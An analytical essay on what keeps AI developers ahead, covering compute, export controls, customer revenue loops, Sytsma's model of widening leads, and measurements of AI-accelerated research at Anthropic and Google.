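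Google had far more compute than either company. But in early September 2026, its best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Google had promised its larger Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and had still not released it. Before Gemini 4 appeared, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the chance that DeepMind would ever have the best model again at zero in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*. It blamed departures from DeepMind's reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of compute, and concluded that Google's cloud business had won the internal competition for chips.

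Gemini 4 Carbon took first place less than two months after Fortune's report, so the forecast was wrong, but the diagnosis may still have been partly right. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google credited the above-trend score of Gemini 4 Argon, released two weeks before Carbon, to more compute and organizational investment. That would make sense if Google had enough chips and money but had used them badly. Google didn't say how much each cause contributed, and only Google can check the claim.

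A company as rich as Google can recover from mistakes that might put a smaller one out of business. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, so it could in principle move chips to DeepMind without waiting for a new data center. It can also rent more, and has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips starting in October 2026, too late for them to have contributed much to Carbon.

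### Anthropic's lead with less compute

Anthropic is the best example of a developer that led with less compute. OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it had a compute advantage over Anthropic (Quartz, 2026), but two months later Anthropic took first place with Fable 5. Anthropic had rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 in May, but those chips probably came too late to train Fable 5, which was released on June 9.

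This counts against a simple version of the resource explanation, in which the company with the most chips always has the best model. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a developer needs a lot of compute to compete. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had more than a million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. That growth figure is shaky because Epoch AI based its 2024 estimate on spending and its 2025 estimate on electrical power. Anthropic's reported spending on compute grew only 2.7-fold between the two years.

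By November, Anthropic may have had almost as much compute as OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If chips grew in line with spending, Anthropic would go from about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 to about nine-tenths a year later. Fable 5.2's first place is therefore a less clear example than Fable 5's of a developer leading with fewer chips.

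### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls provide a rough natural experiment because they reduced some developers' access to compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of their models. If compute matters, Chinese developers should trail those the controls don't affect.

The comparison is rough. Chinese developers have less money as well as fewer chips. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The controls also never cut them off from chips completely, since Nvidia sold weaker ones made for the Chinese market, such as the H800 and H20. Epoch AI has so far estimated only American developers' compute, so nobody can tell from its figures how large the shortage is.

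DeepSeek's R1, which matched o1 in January 2025, showed how far engineering could make up for a lack of chips. Grogan describes three ways DeepSeek saved compute on V3, the model underneath R1. V3 has many specialised parts but uses only a few for each piece of text, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. It also set the amount of training text almost exactly by a ratio DeepMind researchers had published.

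Grogan concludes that large-scale pre-training gives a developer no durable advantage. He points out that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and still got a better model, because it did more with the later stages of training. This is good evidence against judging a developer by its largest pre-training run. It is weaker evidence about total compute, since later training and experiments need chips too, and OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025.

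Grogan also wrote in March 2026 that open models had matched commercial ones on most tasks. That may be true of everyday tasks, but Epoch AI's index shows a gap at the frontier. The next table lists four Chinese open-weight models and the number of months since a closed model first scored at least as high as each.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | First closed model to score as high | Lag |
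|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.4 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 9 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |

Each lag is uncertain by several months. GLM-5.2's score could be anywhere from 149.0 to 159.7, which would put it two to ten months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in hacking and cybersecurity at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

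The gap looked smaller on the Artificial Analysis index that summer. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 57, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. That was four points below Anthropic's new Opus 5 but one above Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released at the end of May. The October revision of the index then cut the scores of Chinese open models by tens of percent, Hospodářské noviny reported. DeepSeek's V4 Flash had scored 50, at about 3 cents per task, in a chart on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. A newer version scored 32 on the revised index. GPT-6 Astra fell much less, from about 65 to 57.

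The revised index contains many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, which the Czech report says suit expensive American models. Developers can't prepare a model for tasks they haven't seen, so the earlier scores may have overstated the ability of models that did well on familiar tests. Ambiguous tasks may also reward long reasoning, in which case part of the new gap reflects how much compute a model uses for each answer. The lag could therefore be longer than five to nine months for difficult work that the older tests didn't cover.

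DeepSeek V4 Pro nevertheless did better than expected for its training compute. It nearly matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of the compute, if Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right. General progress in methods during the eight and a half months between the two releases would have cut the compute needed to about half of GPT-5's. The rest of the apparent saving must have come from better engineering, learning from rivals or an error in the estimate.

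Export controls seem to have left Chinese developers behind but still able to compete. Sytsma adds that DeepSeek closed a gap in ability but not in infrastructure or in the use of AI across the economy. A country that can train a good model may still lack the chips to run it for everyone who could use it.

### How quickly methods reach rivals

Leads in ability have shortened since 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points in February 2024. The longest lead since then, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

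Reasoning models give an idea of how quickly a new method spreads. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and xAI and Anthropic followed in February, so at least three rivals had reasoning models within about five months. They may have taken more or less time than that to develop them, because a rival could have started on the idea before OpenAI announced it, or finished its model well before releasing it.

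The spread of methods between developers is easiest to trace through publications. DeepSeek used research that DeepMind and others had published, and then published its own methods. Secrecy can slow this spread. For example, OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, which made the full reasoning steps hard to copy.

The effect of staff moves is harder to measure. Meta released Muse Spark about nine months after hiring its new team in mid-2025. SemiAnalysis blamed lost staff for part of DeepMind's decline, but DeepMind was back in first place soon afterwards, so enough of its remaining staff must have had any essential knowledge that the departing researchers took with them.

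A developer can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The weaker model learns from examples of good work, so it needs less trial and error, and therefore less compute, to reach a similar level. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. Distillation can shorten a follower's lag but can't remove it, since the follower has to wait until it can use the leader's model. The leader can prevent rivals from distilling its best model by not giving outsiders access to it.

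### Does copying favor the developer with more chips?

The fast spread of new methods seems to help small developers most, since they have more to learn. The opposing argument, that it helps developers with the most compute, depends on those developers using a small rival's method at a larger scale before the rival can build comparable data centers.

Reasoning models partly fit the argument. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 four months after the o1 preview. OpenAI's next big reasoning model, o3, came out in April 2025 and scored 147.1 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek didn't come close to that until December, with V3.2 at 146.6. Once both companies had the method, DeepSeek's lag behind OpenAI, which had more compute, grew from about four months to nearly eight.

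But OpenAI had introduced the method itself, and it announced o3 in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so o3 can't have been a scaled-up version of DeepSeek's idea. The companies that followed another developer into reasoning had mixed results. Grok 4, with the largest training budget in Epoch AI's data for that period, only matched o3's score three months after o3's release. DeepSeek reached almost the same score in December with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute.

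A proper test would need a small developer to take the lead with a new method and then lose it to a larger one that copied the method. No small developer took first place in the rankings from November 2025 to November 2026, so they contain no such case. Larger rivals may have copied small developers' good ideas before those ideas could produce a lead, or small developers may have found fewer good ideas because testing them also takes chips.

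A small developer that did find such a method would have to keep it secret while it built a large data center, unless it could rent spare chips from another company, as Anthropic did from SpaceX. Large AI data centers have taken between one and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, while OpenAI's rivals had o1's approach in four or five months. A developer that had to build would therefore need to keep its secret several times longer than OpenAI did.

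## What happens when customers' payments buy the compute?

Anthropic's customers now pay it more than it spends on all its compute. This raises the strongest objection to treating network effects and control of resources as separate explanations of a lead. If customers' payments buy the chips that make the next Claude better, then customers keep Anthropic ahead, and control of compute is only how they do it.

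The objection is right that the two causes can join into one chain, the reinvestment loop:

more customers → more income → more compute → a better model → still more customers

But customers contribute only money to this loop, and a rival can buy just as many chips with money from elsewhere, such as investors. In a customer feedback loop, by contrast, the leader gains something from its product being used that a rich rival with few users would struggle to buy.

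The two loops also depend on different customers. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The rest give OpenAI conversations to learn from, but they use compute and bring in little revenue beyond some advertising. A bank that pays Anthropic $10 million a year and keeps its data out of training provides revenue but no conversations to learn from. If the reinvestment loop matters more, such a bank is worth more to a developer than a million free users.

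### From Claude's revenue to more chips

Customers' payments did not cover Anthropic's compute in 2025. The company took in about $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on compute, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the company's compute, free use of Claude took up to 7 percent, and training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least 66 percent. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue. After partner fees and marketing, Anthropic still had 66 cents of every dollar of revenue left, mostly for research.

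A developer can earn more from the customers it already has. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. A company that starts using agents can buy far more from Anthropic than it did when its employees only asked questions.

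The loop is slow because Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It ordered much of the compute it used in early 2026 by the middle of 2025, when its revenue over six months was only $1.2 billion. Its suppliers had to trust that customers or investors would pay later. According to company figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026, and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Customers had paid most of its bills, and investors' money had mainly served to back its commitments to suppliers.

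When demand exceeds the compute a developer has ordered, each dollar from customers buys less compute. Anthropic's compute bill rose to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $5 billion for short-term contracts that cost much more than long ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Revenue per dollar of compute, which had climbed from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, fell to about $1.70, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

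A lead in revenue can also weaken within months. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent that quarter, after rising more than 140 percent in the quarter before. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, helped by new models and price cuts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Anthropic earned more than OpenAI, but its lead did not grow in percentage terms. If the loop had been strong and fast, it should have.

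Anthropic's annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue projected over a year) rose by $10 billion in October to $81 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. OpenAI's barely changed between September and the end of November. It was then about $50 billion, almost 20 percent below the company's target, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock*, a German stock-market report citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic pulled ahead that autumn, but the compute ordered with its extra income would mostly arrive in late 2027 or 2028.

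### Contracts that last longer than a lead

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89 percent of the $1.57 trillion in signed compute contracts listed in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). Microsoft comes third with $70.9 billion. The list covers only contracts, so it leaves out the data centers that Google and Meta build for themselves.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
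|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | about 15% | −109% |
| Latest annualized revenue | $81 billion | about $50 billion |
| Signed compute contracts, November 2026 | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |
| Contracts relative to annualized revenue | 8 times | 15 times |

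The two companies calculate revenue differently, so the comparison is rough. The contract totals are also uncertain because they include maximum amounts that a developer may never spend. Anthropic's own filing gives a higher total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute.

A long contract helps a developer stay ahead by reserving chips that a rival might otherwise get. But the developer may have to pay for them even if its customers leave. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, though Anthropic can leave the deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver everything. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 59 percent of its revenue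 on compute. To cover $103 billion with the same share of revenue, it would need about $175 billion a year, more than twice October's level.

The SpaceX agreement is more flexible, but that flexibility also puts Anthropic at risk. The deal has grown since May to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. After the initial periods end in January and March 2027, SpaceX too can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX, a competitor, could take back a large part of Anthropic's compute.

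Less is known about what OpenAI must pay, because most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms. IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, a Chinese news item, reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that OpenAI's disclosed deals imply $614 billion of spending by 2030 and a peak of $184 billion in 2031. OpenAI would owe the money only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so delayed or cancelled projects would reduce the bill. Even so, its revenue would have to more than triple to cover the peak year's compute.

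If customers spend less than expected, the loop can run in reverse, hurting suppliers first. On December 4, 2026, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue was flat, Oracle's shares fell 9.4 percent, CoreWeave's 12.2 percent and chip designer Cerebras's 17.7 percent, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026). Oracle has about $167 billion of debt, including leases, and a credit rating one step above junk. In November, it said it had all the money it needed to fulfil its contract with OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Oracle Secures Funding for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract Targets*. A supplier still seeking loans in December would probably have paid more for them or delivered less compute.

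### Money from investors, parent companies and suppliers

OpenAI depends much more on investors than Anthropic does. In 2025 its costs were $34 billion and its revenue was $13.1 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In the third quarter of 2026, its adjusted operating loss was $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. The company raised its planned compute spending by more than 40 percent between February and July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July plan projected that OpenAI would burn $278 billion in cash, which someone other than its customers would have to provide.

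A developer with less income than the leader can still order as much compute. OpenAI earned about 40 percent less than Anthropic in the third quarter but has signed compute contracts of similar size. As long as investors keep paying the difference, the reinvestment loop can't push OpenAI out. But customers influence a developer's compute through what investors expect them to pay later, as well as through what they pay now. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and few people would invest at that price if they expected the company to stop growing.

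Google, Meta and SpaceXAI can draw on other businesses to pay for compute. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) warned that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI construction. Parmy Olson argued in Bloomberg Opinion that Microsoft, Google and Amazon are better placed than OpenAI and Anthropic to survive a downturn, because they have profitable businesses outside AI and can sell compute no matter which model customers prefer.

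But Olson's argument is about which companies survive, and a company can survive for years without the best model, as Meta did. A rich parent company does give a developer time to recover from setbacks. If Gemini lost half its customers, Google could keep buying chips for it out of advertising income, whereas Anthropic, after a similar loss, would have to cut its research or persuade investors to cover the shortfall.

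Chip and cloud companies also invest in the developers that buy from them. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to investors including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. Amazon already owned nearly 15 percent of Anthropic and Google about 13 percent.

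Critics call this circular financing. Nvidia invests a dollar in Anthropic, Anthropic spends it on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia reports a dollar of sales although no outside customer has paid anything. Money can also flow from the AI developer to the chipmaker. OpenAI, for example, lent Cerebras $1 billion and holds rights to buy its shares. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is. But Anthropic's private sale covers only about 3 percent of its $895 billion of commitments, so it will need far more money from other sources, mainly customers.

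Supplier investment probably helps the runner-up more than any one leader, because a supplier does better with several large customers than with one. Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic total $248 billion. Microsoft received close to half of OpenAI's spending in 2025 and now also sells compute to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, so they earn money from its success even though they compete with it.

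### Sytsma's model of a widening lead

Current figures show that income buys compute, but not whether the resulting lead would keep growing. Sytsma's model gives conditions under which it would. The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: x, in the quality of their AI technology; z, in how widely they deploy it; and h, in their hardware. Sytsma measures the gaps in natural logarithms, so zero means the two are level and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

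Sytsma gives the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. Once it has faded, the gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μ·y + λh·h

In the first equation, λx describes how a technology gap changes by itself. If λx is negative, the follower catches up through imitation and the gap shrinks. If it is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, so the gap grows. The second term represents learning from use, with strength β. This learning depends on the deployment the hardware can support, so the equation uses the smaller of z and h.

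In the second equation, ρ measures how much better technology increases deployment, and λz is the rate at which the deployment gap changes by itself. The last term applies only when planned deployment exceeds what the hardware can support, and τ sets how strongly the shortage limits deployment. In the third equation, y is the income gap, μ measures how much of that gap turns into extra hardware, and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself.

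Suppose all three λ are −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing fed it. If hardware is plentiful, the lead can grow through what Sytsma calls the flywheel. A technology gap of 1 supports a deployment gap of ρ/0.2, and a deployment gap of 1 supports a technology gap of β/0.2. Going once around the loop therefore multiplies the lead by βρ/0.04. The lead grows if this exceeds 1, which gives the condition

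βρ > λx·λz

or, here, βρ > 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.3, the product is 0.09, and the gaps eventually grow by about 10 percent a year. With both at 0.1, the product is 0.01, and they shrink.

If hardware is scarce, deployment can't outgrow it, and the reinvestment loop takes over. In the simplest version, where other investment adjusts at once, the income gap is then x + h. Let μ = 0.1. A technology gap of 1 now supports a hardware gap of 1, because the extra hardware that income pays for, 0.1 × (1 + 1), equals the 0.2 that the hardware gap loses each year. A hardware gap of 1 supports a technology gap of β/0.2. So the lead grows if β exceeds 0.2. The general condition is

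βμ > λx(λh + μ)

When β is 0.3, the gaps grow by about 3 percent a year, so they double in about 23 years, compared with seven years in the flywheel example. If other investment adjusts slowly, the income gap opens later, but the condition stays the same.

The reinvestment condition contains β, which measures how much the leader learns from people using its technology. In Sytsma's model, extra hardware improves the technology only by letting more people use it. If β is zero, the technology won't improve even if the leader spends its whole income on chips.

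### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. In about a fifth of the runs, conditions favored the follower catching up. In about half (2,024 runs), the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years.

| What drove the hundredfold gap | Runs | Median time to reach it |
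|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | 1,942 | about 10 years |
| Reinvestment in hardware | 80 | about 14.5 years, both groups together |
| Flywheel alone | 2 | |

A longer head start made the resulting gap larger but did not make the lead more likely to grow. With quick investment, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent after a three-month head start to 62 percent after two years. But in the other runs where the model predicted a growing lead, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

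The flywheel is driven by learning from use, but its count of only two runs is weaker evidence against the customer explanation than it looks. For parameters drawn from Sytsma's ranges with a negative λx, the flywheel condition holds about 86 percent of the time, while the reinvestment condition holds a little less than half the time. The flywheel rarely lasts until the income gap reaches a hundredfold, because deployment grows until it reaches the limits of the hardware. Sytsma classifies each run by the loop operating at that point, so some of the 80 reinvestment runs probably began as flywheels.

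This fits what happened to Anthropic in 2026, when demand for Claude grew faster than the company's compute. Customers could give a developer a lead, but it would soon need more chips to keep it. The simulations can't show how much customers' data matters compared with their money, because all 80 reinvestment runs also needed learning from use.

### Why it matters which loop is running

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could adopt after the leader had become five times as rich. Full-stack denial combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that stop the leader from turning its income into new hardware. Ecosystem containment uses procurement rules, technical standards and limits on platform access to restrict the leader's sales in other countries. The table shows how often each policy kept the income gap below a hundredfold until year 20, in runs where the gap would otherwise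 have grown that large.

| Policy and cause of the lead | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, no self-reinforcing technology | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Full-stack denial, self-reinforcing technology | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, no self-reinforcing technology | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |
| Ecosystem containment, self-reinforcing technology | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

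In the worked example, β is 0.3 and μ is 0.1. The two sides of the reinvestment condition are 0.03 and 0.02, so the lead grows. Strong denial cuts β and μ by 30 percent each, lowers λx by 0.06 and lowers λh by 0.03. The two sides become about 0.015 and 0.042, and the lead shrinks. But if λx starts at 0.25, the same policy lowers it only to 0.19, so technology still reinforces itself and denial slows the leader without stopping it.

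The success rates for leads without self-reinforcing technology rest on only about 80 runs. Some of those successes may be only delays, since a policy counts as successful if the gap does not reach a hundredfold by year 20. This probably matters little for strong denial, which kept the final gap below fiftyfold in 85.5 percent of the runs.

Sytsma concludes that weak action taken early works better than strong action taken late. The results support this best for self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeded in about a quarter of cases if it began early and in 11.5 percent if it began at the fivefold gap. Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, and at the fivefold gap it worked three times as often as weak denial. A government facing a lead built on reinvestment may therefore have more time than Sytsma's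 conclusion suggests, if it is willing to act forcefully.

### From economic blocs to AI companies

Sytsma built the model for two economic blocs, such as the United States and China with their allies, and left out third parties. AI companies differ from blocs in ways that could make a lead more or less stable. Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to a bloc spending 0.3 to 10 percent of its economic output on AI hardware. Anthropic spends 59 percent of its revenue on compute, so a gap in income could turn into a gap in hardware much faster. If μ were 0.15 in the worked example, β would need to exceed only 0.07 for the lead to grow, and if μ were 0.2, any learning from use would be enough.

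On the other hand, μ measures how far a difference in income becomes a difference in hardware, and investors can weaken that link. OpenAI earns less than Anthropic but has signed for more compute, according to AIStockWire's list. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown faster, so the link remains, but it looks much weaker than their incomes alone would suggest. It would strengthen if investors stopped covering OpenAI's losses. The reinvestment loop is therefore most dangerous to a runner-up when outside money is hard to get.

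The 96 percent share for self-reinforcing technology also needs care, because it depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the draws, or roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, had a positive value, meaning self-reinforcing technology. About 78 percent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the rest. Self-reinforcing technology clearly makes an extreme lead more likely in the model, but the 96 percent doesn't measure how likely such technology is.

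The upper limit of 0.50 comes from estimates of how much faster software would improve if AI did the research. Sytsma assumed that half of this progress matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up stays with the leader. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be about 0.2 and fewer than half of the draws would be positive.

The equations are also linear, so a growing gap never levels off. Sytsma acknowledges that it could level off at a large size if followers caught up faster when they were further behind. AI companies seem likely to catch up this way, since those furthest behind have the most to copy.

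### Adding a direct effect of hardware

Sytsma left out the direct effect of hardware on technology for simplicity, because it is hard to separate from the effects of deployment and income. For AI companies, this is the most important omission. Anthropic uses at least two-thirds of its compute for training, research and internal work, and could use more chips even if it learned nothing from its customers.

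The following extension is not part of Sytsma's model. Let γ measure how much a hardware gap improves the leader's technology directly, by allowing more experiments and larger training runs. The first equation becomes

dx/dt = λx·x + β·min(z, h) + γ·h

When hardware limits deployment, min(z, h) is simply h, so β and γ add up. The condition for reinvestment becomes

(β + γ)μ > λx(λh + μ)

In the worked example, the lead grows if β + γ exceeds 0.2. If customers' data is worth little, with β at 0.05, a γ above 0.15 is enough. Nobody has measured γ for an AI developer. The scaling laws suggest it is positive, but SpaceXAI's weak results despite a large training budget show that extra hardware does not help every company equally.

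Unlike Sytsma's version of reinvestment, the direct effect also creates a loop when hardware is plentiful. With the same values, ρ at 0.2 and no learning from use, the lead grows once γ exceeds 0.2. Customers would then keep the leader ahead entirely through their payments. A law requiring the leader to share its customer data would not stop such a lead, but a rival with enough investor money could still match it.

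## What changes when AI does the research?

Self-reinforcing technology produced nearly all the extreme leads in Sytsma's simulations. An AI developer could acquire such technology through the research feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI:

better AI → faster AI research → still better AI

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme version of AI doing AI research. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design an even better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. But developers also need chips to test ideas and train models, so this feedback loop may help some of them much more than others.

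### Software, chip designs and chip factories

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the researchers Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill split the loop into three. AI can improve the software used to build AI, design better chips, or run the robots and factories that make chips. They give rough estimates for each:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Possible gain in effective compute |
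|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The percentages assume that AI does all the work in that loop and that nothing like regulation or war interferes. The chance rises to 75 percent with software and chip technology together, and to 90 percent with all three loops.

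Full automation would bring a jump in speed, but progress could slow down again afterwards as further improvements get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. In a simple model where AI does all the research, each doubling takes

2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. Davidson and a colleague put r at 1.2 for software, which would make each doubling 11 percent quicker than the last. If r were 0.8, each would take 19 percent longer. Starting from a doubling time of three months, a thousandfold improvement would take about 19 months in the first case and just over six years in the second. The estimate of r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so it leaves open which case applies.

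The software loop needs compute but no customers. A developer can watch its own researchers work and generate its own data for automating their jobs. Customers help only by paying for the chips, which investors can also do.

To improve chip technology, an AI developer would need chip companies as partners or customers, as well as a large data center. Much of the knowledge belongs to engineers at companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML, and experienced engineers often teach it to newcomers in person. This is one area where having particular customers could keep a developer ahead, for example if TSMC let Anthropic learn from how TSMC's engineers used Claude. But a better Nvidia chip would help every developer that could buy it. Google, which designs its own chips, could keep more of the gain from improving them.

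Chip production needs factories, robots and raw materials, which a developer can't replace with more users or more chips. Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, probably in the United States. If progress also depended on better chip technology and more chip production, power would spread across the industrial base, and countries such as China and the Gulf states would matter more. A single dominant developer is therefore most likely if software improvements alone can sustain the explosion.

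### When chips can do research

A developer that bought more chips used to need more people to decide what to run on them. Now it can use some of those chips to run AI researchers. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Human experts take years to train and can resign, but a developer can add another copy of a model as soon as it has a free chip.

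Google DeepMind's head of self-improving AI described the same change. According to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), he wrote that the self-improvement loop speeds up when a team that refines models asks for a quota of Gemini 4 Argon instead of chips.

Suppose the speed of research is the square root of the product of labor and experiments. With a fixed human staff, doubling the chips doubles only the experiments, and research goes 41 percent faster. If AI running on the chips also supplies the labor, doubling the chips doubles both, and research goes twice as fast. A rival with the same size staff but half the leader's chips would work at 71 percent of the leader's speed when humans supply the labor, and at 50 percent when AI does.

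The need to run experiments could limit how quickly AI can improve AI. An agent may propose a training method in minutes, but testing it can take weeks on thousands of chips. If experiments take up half of a project's time, even researchers who thought infinitely fast could only halve the total.

Estimates differ widely on how much faster research staff would have to work for AI progress to double. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety organisation Redwood Research guesses about five times as fast. Anthropic thought it would take about a 40-fold speed-up, roughly ten times the gain it had observed.

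A shortage of experiments slows every developer, but it doesn't help a rival with few chips. Suppose experiments count for 80 percent of research speed and labor for 20 percent. Doubling the chips then makes even human-led research 74 percent faster, so AI labor adds little to an already large advantage. The Decoder reported that in Anthropic's scenario of fully self-improving AI, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress.

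### What Anthropic and Google measured

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. For *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had its own models rate the work using Slack messages and other records. The ratings follow a scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. An AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

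The 26 percent is a share of the work, not a measure of speed. If that share took no human time and the rest went at the old pace, the staff would get through about 35 percent more work.

Staff surveys measure speed more directly but less reliably. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. By October, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers little weight because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

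METR instead compared the test scores of successive models, after spending 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. On that estimate, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

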